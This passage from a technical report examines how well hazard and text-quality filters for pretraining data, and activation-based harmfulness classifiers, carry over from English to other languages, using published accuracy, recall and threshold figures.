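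The six methods would probably lose different amounts of accuracy in a new language. Word pairs and lists of names depend on spelling, so they should lose the most. Claude with written rules may lose the least, because it needs no labelled examples and can read many languages. It is too expensive to run on a whole corpus but not on a sample, so a developer could have a large model judge a few thousand Swahili pages and compare its judgments with the small classifier's. Given what happened with the second step, someone should also read some of the pages on which the two disagree.

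### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford filtered out medical knowledge instead of weapons knowledge. They removed individual tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads, while the other two teams removed whole documents. Most documents in their corpus contained at least a little medical text. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing whole documents therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical passages in the documents that remain.

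The difference between document filtering and token filtering was large at 1.8 billion parameters, the biggest size trained. A model trained on document-filtered data did as badly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less computation. With token filtering, the model did as badly as an unfiltered one trained with more than 7,000 times less computation.

One argument for filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents involves text in a second language. GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents and found that it had picked up some basic French from short passages inside them, such as quoted sentences. Some pipelines sort documents by language and send the English ones to an English classifier, which would probably miss a hazardous French paragraph in an English page. A token-level filter could remove just that paragraph if its encoder could read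 French.

A token filter has to classify every token, and Rathi and Radford found that the choice of encoder affected how well it did so. They trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors of several encoders and measured F1 on held-out text, using a validation set of mostly academic papers and a test set of web pages. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| Encoder | F1, validation | F1, test |
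|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large, 395 million parameters | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| New 65-million-parameter encoder, trained on educational web pages | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Two small language models, one reading forwards and one backwards | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Half of the encoder's training text taken from PubMed | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Models enlarged to 113 million parameters | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Models enlarged to 224 million parameters | 0.856 | 0.894 |

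Rathi and Radford conclude that small encoders built for the task beat large general ones. Training on text from the target field added only 0.004 on the validation set and lost 0.003 on the test set. Most of the gain came from reading in both directions with two models, from switching to educational web pages and a new encoder, and from size, none of which depends on English.

Rathi and Radford filtered the corpus with each classifier, setting every threshold to remove exactly 20% of the tokens. The classifiers with higher F1 still produced better filters. Since every filter removed the same share of tokens, this difference came from how well the classifiers ranked documents rather than from where their scores lay. A classifier that ranks documents less well in a new language would therefore probably filter less well there, even with an adjusted threshold.

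Rathi and Radford also found that a token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents did only slightly worse than one trained on labels for each token. This could help in other languages, because judging whether a Swahili page is hazardous is much easier than marking its hazardous words. However, they used English web pages from the FineWeb-Edu dataset and report no test in another language, so the approach still needs testing there.

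### A specialised English encoder or a multilingual one

The table below shows the language of each filter's parts, as far as the three accounts and their datasets make it clear.

| Filter | Labels | Classifier model | Keywords | Text to filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | PubMed papers: not given. Web pages: from an English corpus | ModernBERT-Large, English | Not given; the printed sample is English terms, Latin names and codes | Main corpus: English. Rest of the last-stage mix: not given |
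| Chen and colleagues | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Rathi and Radford | Academic papers: not given. Web pages: English | Trained half on English web pages, half on PubMed papers (language not given) | None | English web pages |

Only ModernBERT and the two web corpora, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, are clearly English. Where the published accounts don't state a language, English is often a reasonable guess. The accounts don't establish that the filters are English-only, though people often describe them that way.

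A developer choosing an encoder has to weigh a better score in English against some ability to handle other languages. Rathi and Radford's results give a rough size for the English gain. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 in F1 over ModernBERT-Large, and every other ready-made encoder they tried did worse than ModernBERT. The loss in other languages can be far larger, as in the comparison by Pires and colleagues, where an English-only encoder's F1 fell to near zero in languages with a different script.

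As an invented example, suppose that a specialised encoder catches 94% of hazardous documents in English and 10% in other languages, while a multilingual encoder catches 88% and 75%. If 2% of hazardous documents are in other languages, the specialised encoder catches more overall, 92% against 88%. The multilingual encoder catches more once that share exceeds about 8.5%. The real share is unknown, and it may differ a lot from the share of ordinary text in other languages, because so much science is written in English.

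Overall recall also doesn't show which languages the misses are in. At a 2% share, the specialised encoder has better overall recall but misses nine out of ten hazardous documents in Russian or Swahili.

A developer can also use both encoders, sending English documents to the specialised one and the rest to the multilingual one. Identifying the language takes little compute, and with the same invented figures the pair catches 94% in English and 75% in other languages. This requires a second classifier with its own threshold, and pages that mix languages remain a problem. The methods that helped most in Rathi and Radford's work might also improve a multilingual encoder and narrow the gap in English, but Rathi and Radford did not report trying this.

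### No test by language

None of the three accounts gives recall for each language. A search of recent preprints found no such breakdown for any weapons filter. It returned papers on other topics, mostly text quality, such as *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026). The search did not cover news or company websites, and developers may have run unpublished tests.

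Developers' reports on their own models could also include such figures. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a model with downloadable weights that trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection AI's safety filtering removed sexual content and personal data from the training text. The report describes no filter for weapons knowledge and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work. Other developers may do more. The open Swiss model Apertus, for example, had a toxicity filter for several languages, though toxic language is a different target from weapons knowledge.

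According to the Beam report, multilingual web pages made up 5% of the training mixture, or about 1.2 trillion tokens. That is more than twice the size of the entire corpus on which O'Brien and colleagues tested their filter.

The order of steps in Reflection AI's pipeline would also affect a hazard filter's recall. The pipeline first sorted web pages into mathematics, code and science collections, using a small classifier for each, and then divided the remaining pages into English and non-English. A Spanish virology page would go into the science collection if the science classifier identified it, and into the general non-English collection if not. These collections then went through different quality filters. A hazard filter applied only to the science collection would miss every page that the science classifier had missed, so its overall recall would again be the product of the recall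 at two stages, both affected by language.

Estimating a filter's recall in a language to within five percentage points takes only about 250 hazardous documents in that language, if recall is near 80%. Getting those documents is harder, because someone who knows both the language and the science has to find or check them. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for making the WMDP questions and the accompanying collections of papers.

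## Text-quality classifiers carried from English to over a hundred languages

Text quality is easier to test than hazard because most languages on the web have plenty of good and bad pages, and judging them doesn't require knowledge of virology. Researchers have also run quality classifiers over whole web corpora in many languages, so these classifiers are the closest published match for a multilingual hazard filter.

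A quality classifier scores each web page by how useful it would be as training text, and the developer keeps the pages that score highest. The method became established in English. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages, rates a page's educational value from 0 to 5. Language models trained on 38 billion tokens of the collection's highest-rated text did about as well as models trained on 350 billion unselected tokens. The classifier behind DCLM, the web corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered for biology, estimates how much a page resembles the instructions and answers used to train chatbots.

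To do the same in other languages, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, trained a separate classifier for each of 20 languages. Their good examples were mostly exam questions and pairs of instructions and answers, up to 80,000 per language, and the poor examples were an equal number of random web pages. This method needs good examples in every language, and the smaller of their two example sets already had too few in Danish.

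### Borrowing scores from an English classifier

The alternative is to reuse a classifier that already works in English. A project called MuRating did this for 17 languages with the help of machine translation, but its code, classifier and data are not public. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Vinko Sabolčec and three colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL extended the approach to 100 languages besides English. Their method has four steps:

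1. They took a random 0.1% of the web text in each of the 100 languages and had a language model, Qwen3-32B, translate it into English. This gave about 5 million translated documents and took about 750 hours on H100 graphics processors.
2. They scored the translations with an English quality classifier. They tried both FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's. They also scored about a million pages that were in English to begin with.
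3. They ran the original, untranslated pages through a multilingual encoder, either XLM-RoBERTa or mmBERT, and left the encoder itself unchanged.
4. They trained a small network with two hidden layers to predict the English classifier's score from the vector of the original page.

The finished classifier uses the vector of a Danish or Tamil page to predict the score that the English classifier would give an English version, so the page doesn't need to be translated.

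Sabolčec and colleagues translated pages from the other languages into English, rather than the reverse, because this kept the variety of the real multilingual web in the training examples and because the translation models were better at translating into English. They also told the model to preserve the formatting, style and even typos, since tidying up a badly written page would raise its score.

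Translation takes a small part of the compute needed for a filter like this. Messmer and colleagues needed about 4,000 hours on the same kind of processor to compute the vectors for their 20 languages. A developer can then train further heads on those vectors, including one for hazards, with very little extra compute. The team used only the first 512 word pieces of each page. That is probably enough to judge whether a page is well written, but a hazardous passage further down would not affect the score.

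### The version trained on English alone

Sabolčec and colleagues tested how many languages the training examples need by training versions of the classifier on different sets of languages. They used each version to select the best 10% of the web text in English and 20 other languages, then trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on the selected text. The table gives the average accuracy of these models on nine multiple-choice benchmarks, adjusted for the length of the answers.

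| Languages of the classifier's training examples | Accuracy of the language model |
|---|---|
| No classifier | 38.5% |
| English only | 40.8% |
| English and 5 others | 41.2% |
| English and 10 others | 40.8% |
| English and 20 others | 41.4% |
| English and 40 others | 41.2% |
| English and 100 others | 41.4% |

The second row shows zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, which works well. The English-only classifier produced 2.3 of the 2.9 points that the full version gained. The remaining 0.6 points may be noise. Going from 5 extra languages to 10 lowered the result by 0.4, and when Turki and colleagues, from the same laboratory, retrained a French quality classifier on a different random sample of examples, the accuracy of the resulting language model changed by 0.8 points.

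The English-only version helped less on CulturalBench, a set of questions about life and customs in different countries. The team took an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens and trained it on 63 billion more, once with text chosen by each classifier. Its score rose from 57.6% to 61.6% with the full classifier's text and to 59.3% with the English-only classifier's text.

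There is only thin evidence that a classifier trained only on English pages discards local knowledge by favouring the subjects those pages cover. The English-only version scored 5 points lower than the full classifier on questions about China, 4 points lower on Brazil, the same on France, and 2 points higher on Japan. The published scores are multiples of 1/59 for China and 1/25 for Brazil, so the gaps may be three questions for China and one for Brazil. On INCLUDE, a set of exam questions with regional content, 1-billion-parameter models in Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese averaged 35.3% with the English-only classifier and 36.0% with the full one.

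A hazard classifier might have the same weakness with local names for diseases. These benchmarks could hardly detect it, because they test a language model trained on billions of tokens, and a few misjudged pages make no visible difference to the scores.

### Lower scores in the same order

Few benchmarks for language models exist outside the larger languages, so Sabolčec and colleagues also examined the classifier's scores directly. They had a language model write encyclopedia-style articles in eight languages, including Kazakh, Assamese and Basque, and compared the scores of these articles with those of ordinary web pages. They repeated the comparison with versions of the classifier trained on English plus 5 to 100 other languages.

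When a version of the classifier had no training examples in a language, scores in that language were lower, but the articles still scored above the web pages. The classifier separated the two better as the team added training languages. The pattern held even in Basque, which has no known relatives, so the classifier did not need training examples from a closely related language.

This is the threshold shift described earlier, in a classifier for web text. The result does not rule out a loss of separation, because an encyclopedia article and a random web page differ so much that a classifier could lose much of its precision and still tell them apart.

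Few models can write convincing articles in languages beyond the top 100, so the team instead had three large language models rate web pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions. These ratings correlated positively with the classifier's scores in every language they showed, except for gpt-oss-120b's ratings in Asháninka, spoken in Peru, and Gemma 3's ratings in Hote, spoken in Papua New Guinea.

A positive correlation is an easy standard to meet, and the judges may not read these languages well either. When a judge and the classifier disagree, either could be wrong, and they may agree because both rely on features visible without knowing the language, such as headings, dates, and text length.

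### Nordic examples and French text

Turki and colleagues measured how much the choice of training language matters. They used a classifier trained on French examples as the reference and trained others on groups of related languages. Each classifier scored the same French web pages. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each classifier's ranking of the pages and the reference classifier's ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

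| Languages of the training examples | Correlation with the French classifier |
|---|---|
| Six Romance languages, including French | 0.89 |
| Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian | 0.89 |
| Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Icelandic | 0.88 |
| Five Germanic languages, including English | 0.88 |
| Seven Slavic languages | 0.84 |
| Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Punjabi, Marathi | 0.72 |
| Five Romance languages, without French | 0.71 |

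A classifier trained on Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, which are unrelated to French, ranked French pages almost exactly as one trained partly on French did. But the weak result for the five languages of India and Pakistan shows that the language of the labels does matter. The result may be weak because most of these languages have much less text in XLM-RoBERTa's training data than the European languages do. If so, English should be a good source of labels, since it has the most text.

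The last row is odd, because Spanish and Italian are much closer to French than Swedish is. Turki and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned grammatical patterns of Spanish and Italian that don't quite fit French. Part of the drop comes from the training examples, which were a larger and more mixed set than the other classifiers in the table used. With that set, even the Romance version that included French reached only 0.78. But the Nordic version still reached 0.88 with it, so the training set doesn't fully explain the odd result.

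The classifiers ranked French pages in nearly the same order but agreed much less on the scores themselves. The cut-off for the top 10% of French pages was 0.045 with the French classifier and 0.027 with the Nordic one. A developer who applied the French classifier's cut-off to the Nordic scores would keep less French text than intended.

The Nordic classifier selected French text as well as the French one did. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the text it selected averaged 41.5%, compared with 40.9% for the French classifier's selection and 39.5% for unfiltered text. The 0.6-point gap between the two classifiers is smaller than the 0.8-point shift from resampling the examples.

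Two classifiers that agree on the overall ranking can also disagree extremely about a single page, though one misranked page doesn't matter in a quality filter. The French classifier gave a page of psalms a score of 0.0000, which put it near the bottom of more than 300 million French pages. The classifier trained on the other five Romance languages gave it 0.994 and ranked it about 83,000th.

Turki and colleagues tested language models in French, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese, which all have a lot of text in XLM-RoBERTa's training data. They list transfer to Swahili and Urdu as future work.

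### Arabic, Thai and Chinese without labels

*Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) reached similar results with a different encoder and human ratings. To build the test set, the team had 15 people rate 511 English web pages for educational value, with three ratings per page, and machine-translated the pages into 35 European languages. For training, three large language models labelled up to 500,000 web pages in each language, and the team trained small heads on an unchanged multilingual encoder, Snowflake Arctic Embed.

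A head trained on the test language had an average correlation of 0.739 with the human ratings. A head trained on other languages from the same family reached 0.725, and one trained only on languages from outside the family reached 0.704. The best of the three language models that supplied the labels reached 0.699 when it rated the pages directly. Training without labels in the test language therefore lowered the correlation only slightly, at least on this task.

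The encoder mattered more. Performance was noticeably worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque than in the other languages, which Ali and colleagues attribute to how little text in those languages the encoder was trained on. Accuracy on XNLI was also lowest in the languages with the least training text.

The team then applied the heads, trained on all 35 European languages, to Arabic, Thai and Mandarin Chinese. The heads' training data included none of these languages or their scripts. The heads' scores correlated with human ratings about as well as they had for the European languages. Language models trained on text the heads selected did better than models trained on text selected by FineWeb2's hand-written rules. Training the heads on labels in 35 languages made this an easier case than transfer from English alone. Arabic, Thai and Chinese also have plenty of web text, and the encoder had probably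 trained on a lot of it. The results are therefore a good sign for languages that are new to the classifier head, but not for languages that are nearly new to the encoder.

*Judging Quality Across Languages* also reports training the encoder along with the head. Each pass over the data took hours instead of about a minute, and the correlation levelled off at a clearly lower value than when only the head was trained. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their English encoder for biology, so a developer who moves to a multilingual encoder should probably test it with and without fine-tuning. Neither group tested whether fine-tuning on English labels alone damages the alignment between languages.

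### A share of each language or a fixed score

All these projects set the threshold separately for each language, as a share of the text. Sabolčec and colleagues kept the top 10% of every language. Messmer and colleagues kept 10% of the Chinese, German and French text, 56% of the Arabic and 65% of the Danish, so that about 70 billion tokens would remain in each language.

Ali and colleagues argue for this practice for a different reason. Heads trained on labels from the Gemma model gave the highest scores, followed by heads trained on labels from Mistral and then Llama, though their rankings agreed closely, with correlations above 0.87. Because the scores differ, a fixed rule such as "keep everything that scores 3 or more" would keep a different amount of text for each head, even within one language.

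A threshold shift does not change the ranking, so the quality experiments would have succeeded however large the shift was. With a fixed threshold, the teams would have lost most of their text in any language with a large shift.

Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues both used fixed thresholds for their weapons filters. A fixed threshold's failures are harder to notice in a hazard filter than in a quality filter. A quality filter removes low-scoring pages, so a developer whose Swahili scores are too low ends up with hardly any Swahili text and is likely to notice. With a hazard filter, hazardous pages that score too low stay in the corpus, which looks normal.

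A hazard filter could also remove a fixed share of each language, but that fails if one language has much more technical text than another. In an invented example, hazard scores average 0 for most pages, 2 for harmless technical pages and 3 for hazardous pages, all with a standard deviation of 1. Hazardous pages are too rare to affect the totals. In English, 2% of pages are technical, and a threshold of 1.76 removes 5% of the text. The table compares keeping that threshold with removing the top 5% of each language.

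| Language | Fixed threshold: text removed | Fixed threshold: recall | Top 5%: text removed | Top 5%: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 89% | 5% | 89% |
| All scores lower by 1 | 0.7% | 59% | 5% | 89% |
| 20% of pages are technical | 15% | 89% | 5% | 61% |
| Both | 4.7% | 59% | 5% | 61% |

When scores are lower, a fixed threshold reduces recall by 30 points, and removing a fixed share of pages, the highest-scoring 5%, avoids the loss. In a language with ten times as much technical text, the fixed threshold avoids the loss instead. Removing the top 5% there leaves 39% of the hazardous pages in the corpus, because harmless science pages take their place in the 5%.

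The last row is the most troublesome. The fixed threshold removes 4.7% of the text, almost the same as in English, but recall drops to 59%, so a developer who checks only the share of removed pages would not notice the problem. Russian could be a language like this, because it has a large scientific literature and a Russian web corpus could hold more technical text than an English one.

A developer can separate the two causes without any hazardous documents by translating harmless English pages into Russian and scoring both versions with the classifier. The subjects are identical, so the average difference in scores estimates the shift. The developer can then lower the threshold by that amount instead of guessing what share of pages to remove. Sabolčec and colleagues have millions of pages in 100 languages, paired with English translations, which would suit this purpose, although they used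 them only for training. Machine translations may score a little differently from pages originally written in the language, and the method corrects only the part of the change that is the same for every page.

### Why good pages are easier to find than dangerous ones

Even with the right threshold, the quality results are limited evidence about hazards, because quality filters select a large share of the text, while hazardous documents are likely to make up less than 0.1% of it. The Nordic and French classifiers' scores have a correlation of 0.88. If the scores are jointly normal, about two thirds of the pages in one classifier's top 10% are also in the other's, but the overlap falls to about 40% for the top 0.1%.

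A quality filter can tolerate such substitutions. If the Nordic classifier replaces a third of the selected French pages with others that are nearly as good, the language model trained on them should be about as good too, which fits the tie between the two classifiers. A hazard filter can't make up for missing one hazardous document by catching a similar one.

Quality also depends partly on form, which carries over well between languages because a list of brands or an essay plan is recognisable without understanding the words. Turki and colleagues read some of the French pages on which their classifiers disagreed most. The French classifier rated a shop page with an empty cart and an alphabetical list of brands highly, but the Nordic classifier rejected it. A classifier trained on many languages moved a school essay with labelled parts (introduction, thesis, antithesis, conclusion) up from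 about 19 millionth place to about 10,000th.

The team acknowledges that it can't tell whether the classifiers transfer a general notion of quality or just the formatting of their good examples, such as Wikipedia markup and instruction templates. This hardly matters for selecting training text, because formatting is a useful guide to quality. But a review article on how a virus spreads and a paper on how to make it spread faster may have the same headings, the same style and most of the same vocabulary. A hazard classifier has to separate them by content, which is when the encoder's knowledge of the language matters most.

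In an experiment closer to this problem, the team replaced the random web pages used as poor examples with pages that an earlier classifier had scored between the 50th and 75th percentiles. Many of these were fluent but of little value, such as school newsletters. The accuracy of the French language model rose from 40.9% to 41.7%, a gain about the size of the noise, and the gain in Spanish was smaller. In both cases the classifier had examples in the language it was judging, so the result doesn't show whether such a fine distinction carries over to a language without labels.

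The rarity of hazards would also complicate the method. If one web page in 10,000 were hazardous, a random sample of 5 million pages would contain about 500 hazardous ones across 100 languages, most of them in the few largest languages. The network could reach a low error by giving every page a low score. A developer would first have to raise the share of hazardous pages in the sample, for example by picking out pages on biology and chemistry, or else translate labelled English documents.

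Sabolčec and colleagues suggest toxicity filters for future research, and Ali and colleagues suggest adult-content filters. Neither group has reported testing such a filter. A toxicity test would be more informative about weapons filters than an adult-content test, because insults and threats can appear on pages of any format, so a classifier would have to rely on the words.

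## A harmfulness classifier tested in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues built a classifier for harmful chatbot prompts from the internal activations of chat models and tested it in 23 languages. Such a classifier resembles a hazard classifier more closely than a quality classifier does, because whether a prompt is harmful depends on what it asks for, and its formatting is a poor clue.

On average, three chat models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The gap might arise because the models' activations contain too little information about harm in languages such as Swahili or Amharic, or because they contain that information but it doesn't lead to a refusal. In the second case, a hazard classifier trained without Swahili labels could still rank Swahili text correctly and would only need a new threshold.

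### Models, languages and prompts

The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, all with downloadable weights. The team sorted the languages into tiers by their share of the Common Crawl web archive.

| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | Above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
| Medium-resource | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian |
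| Low-resource | Below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |

Researchers have no agreed cut-off for calling a language low-resource, and a language's tier depends on what they count. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) also uses 0.1% but counts websites, and it classes Hindi as low-resource with a share of 0.04%.

The harmful prompts came from three English collections of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions for chatbots. Google Translate produced the versions in the other languages. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts for testing, and separate ones for training.

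### Scoring a prompt by projection

When a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Write *h*(*x*) for the activations of prompt *x* at one chosen layer. Aziz and colleagues averaged *h* over the harmful training prompts in the ten high-resource languages, did the same for the harmless ones, and took the difference:

*v* = (average *h* of harmful prompts) − (average *h* of harmless prompts)

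The result is a direction in the space of activations, pointing from harmless towards harmful. To score a new prompt, they projected its activations onto that direction, which means measuring how far along it the prompt lies:

score(*x*) = *h*(*x*)·*v* / |*v*|

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, with an average of (4, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 5) for harmless ones. Then *v* is (3, −4), with length 5. The average harmful prompt scores 1.6 and the average harmless one −3.4, so the threshold halfway between them is −0.9. An English prompt at (3, 2) scores 0.2 and counts as harmful. If its Swahili translation is at (1, 2), it scores −1.0 and counts as harmless. If every prompt's score drops by the same amount in Swahili, this is a threshold shift, and lowering the threshold by 1.2 for Swahili corrects it.

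The prompts in each high-resource language have the same mix of harmful and harmless examples, so the part of the activations that depends only on the language cancels out when the averages are subtracted. The shift in the example can still happen, because *v* can partly line up with the difference between Swahili and English.

### Rankings that survive and scores that fall

The AUROC of these scores stayed above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, although the direction came from only ten of them. In all three models, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models contain the information about harm but fail to act on it.

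An AUROC of 0.85 shows that the classifier's scores carry some information about which items are hazardous, but it is low for a filter. As in the invented Swahili example, a filter at that level that catches 95% of hazardous items also removes more than half of the harmless ones. With the same kind of scores, it would remove 25% of harmless items at an AUROC of 0.95 and 5% at 0.99. A language at 0.85 could therefore need much more than a new threshold.

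Lowering the threshold can fully correct for the lower scores only if scores fall by the same amount for harmful and harmless prompts. If they fall further for harmful prompts, the classifier has also become worse at separating the two.

The team then built a version that projects the activations onto ten directions instead of one and feeds the ten scores to a small logistic classifier, again trained only on high-resource languages. Over a range of calibration settings, this raised the average F1 in the six low-resource languages from 0.776 with a single direction to 0.810, so one direction already gave most of the performance.

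The table shows how the models and the classifier did on the six low-resource languages. For these results, the team set the classifier's threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in each language.

| Model | Harmful prompts that the model refused | Harmful prompts that the classifier caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% | 67.9% |

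The contrast is sharpest for Qwen in Amharic, where the model refused 4.4% of harmful prompts but the classifier caught 83.6%. This is strong evidence that a model's activations can contain much more information about harmfulness than its behaviour in a language shows. Llama's classifier was the weakest, missing nearly a third of the harmful prompts even after calibration.

### Resetting the threshold with a few examples

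Calibration often needed very few labels. For Qwen, F1 improved sharply in most low-resource languages after one or two labelled examples per class. Gemma also gained most from the first few examples. For Llama, a few examples helped most in Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

It is not surprising that so few examples can be enough. In the invented English case, with mean scores of 0 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the best balanced threshold is 1.5, which gives 93% recall and a 7% false-positive rate. A developer who has only one hazardous and one harmless score and sets the threshold halfway between them gets 89% recall and an 11% false-positive rate on average. But the result depends heavily on which two examples the developer has, and 5% of the time they put the threshold so high that recall is below 63%.

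Aziz and colleagues also calibrated the threshold on one low-resource language and used it in another. The table gives the average F1.

| Model | Calibrated on the same language | Calibrated on another low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.843 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.804 | 0.628 |

For Gemma, the language of the calibration examples hardly mattered. Swahili reached 0.97 or 0.98 with examples from nearly any of the six languages, plausibly because Gemma's scores fall by a similar amount in all of them. For Llama, a threshold set on another language was close to useless. Its F1 of 0.628 is below the roughly 0.70 it would get by labelling every prompt in this mix harmful, if F1 treats harmful prompts as the class to find.

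The team found no stable pattern by language family or script. Transfer between Swahili and Yoruba, both Niger-Congo languages, varied a lot from model to model. A developer would therefore need labels in several low-resource languages to test, for each encoder, whether languages can share thresholds.

A larger comparison suggests that a new threshold recovers only part of the loss. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 decision models in 14 languages. Decision models are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each possible answer. They set each model's threshold so that 95% of the English answers it accepted were correct. At the same threshold, 90.0% of accepted answers in Tamil were correct. Resetting the threshold for each language brought the average outside English to 93.7% with 50 labelled items and 94.7% with 200.

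The reset reduced the share of answers the models could accept, because confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with an AUROC of 0.853 in Tamil, down from 0.895 in English. To get back to 95%, the models could accept only 60% of their Tamil answers, compared with 85% in English.

### Ten source languages instead of one

Aziz and colleagues computed their harmfulness direction from ten languages, while most published hazard classifiers were trained only on English. Averaging over ten languages should cancel some of each language's quirks, so their direction may work better than one computed from English labels alone.

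Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained a classifier on the same Qwen model's activations using only English prompts. When the comparison prompts were plainly harmless, its AUROC was 0.991 in Swahili and 0.977 in Amharic, so English labels seem to be enough for that kind of test.

In preliminary tests for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier that blocks harmful chatbot requests, a version trained only on English missed translated harmful prompts far more often than English ones. This could happen even if the classifier still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones in each language, because the threshold that works for English may be too high for other languages.

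Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, computed a direction from English prompts alone and applied it to prompts translated into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers had corrected the translations. The researchers measured the gap between the average harmful and the average harmless prompt along the English direction, as a percentage of the same gap in English. It was below 10% for nearly every pairing of model and language, the exception being Swahili in Llama, at 27%. In several pairings the gap was negative, so harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones.

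If the spread of the scores stayed the same, a gap one tenth as wide would reduce an AUROC of 0.99 to about 0.59. That seems to contradict the figures from Balani and Panda, who also tested Qwen in Swahili and Amharic. The two experiments used different prompts and translations. They also used different methods: Oppong and colleagues measured the difference of averages at one fixed layer, while Balani and Panda trained a classifier and picked the layer that worked best in English. Either difference could contribute to the discrepancy. Oppong and colleagues add that the splitting of Amharic words into many pieces probably distorts the measurement.

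How much a model has learned from a language may matter too. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages. In its middle layers, the direction for harm was almost the same in English as in the Indian languages, with a cosine of about 0.9 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). In the African languages, the cosine with English was between −0.15 and 0.15 for every pairing of model and language except Swahili in Llama.

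### Translated prompts and obvious harms

All the main results depend on Google's translations, and machine translation can make a test easier. Du and colleagues tested their models on the same questions translated by a person and by a language model. The models did better on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. On XNLI, for example, average accuracy was 81.2% with human translations and 87.1% with machine translations.

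Aziz and colleagues partly checked for this by testing the classifier on IndoSafety, a collection of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited. They set the threshold using one harmful and one harmless example. The best classifiers reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) of 0.902 for Gemma, 0.893 for Qwen and 0.713 for Llama. The harmless prompts were still machine translations, so the two classes differed in origin as well as content.

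Prompts about privacy leaks, misleading information and excessive reliance on chatbots accounted for most of the errors on IndoSafety. Aziz and colleagues suggest that such prompts are worded less directly than requests for weapons. A weapons filter could still make errors on a paper about how a virus spreads between animals, because the paper's wording may be as indirect as anything in IndoSafety.

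The test's most serious weakness is that its harmless prompts are easy to distinguish from the harmful ones. A request for bomb-making instructions and a request for a recipe differ in topic, tone and vocabulary, so a classifier can tell them apart even if it processes the language poorly. Balani and Panda dispute the conclusion for this reason, and find that the results change in low-resource languages when the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones.

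In Du and colleagues' comparison, accuracy at naming a text's topic hardly changed between languages, even with human translations. Accuracy at judging toxicity, also with human translations, fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai. A hazard filter needs both skills. One trained in English can probably recognise virology pages in other languages, but it may be less able to separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

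### Documents are longer than prompts

Each prompt in these tests contains little besides the request. A long web page may have only one hazardous paragraph, and a method that compresses the whole text into one list of activations may miss it. Even with prompts, *Before the Last Token* reports that classifiers reading only the activations at the end miss many prompts written to get around safety training, because the evidence comes earlier in the text.

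Chat models also go through safety training that teaches them to refuse harmful requests, which encourages them to distinguish such requests from others. XLM-RoBERTa and mmBERT had no such training. A developer could use a chat model's activations to filter a corpus, but these models are roughly twenty times the size of ModernBERT-Large, the encoder that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for their biology filter.

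### A threshold for each language in a corpus filter

Even if these results carry over and a hazard classifier needs only a new threshold in each language, a balanced threshold like the one in these tests would not suit a web corpus. Almost all web text is harmless, so a developer would choose the threshold for a particular recall, say 95%. That requires knowing how low the scores of hazardous documents go, which takes many more examples than finding the midpoint between two groups.

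The simplest method is to collect hazardous documents in the language, score them, and set the threshold so that exactly 95% of them score above it. Recall on new documents will differ from 95% by chance, and the table shows how low it can go. These figures hold for any distribution of scores, provided the collected documents are a random sample of the hazardous documents in that language.

| Hazardous documents in the sample | Threshold | Recall in the unluckiest 5% of samples |
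|---|---|---|
| 20 | Lowest score | Below 86% |
| 100 | Fifth-lowest score | Below 91% |
| 200 | Tenth-lowest score | Below 92% |

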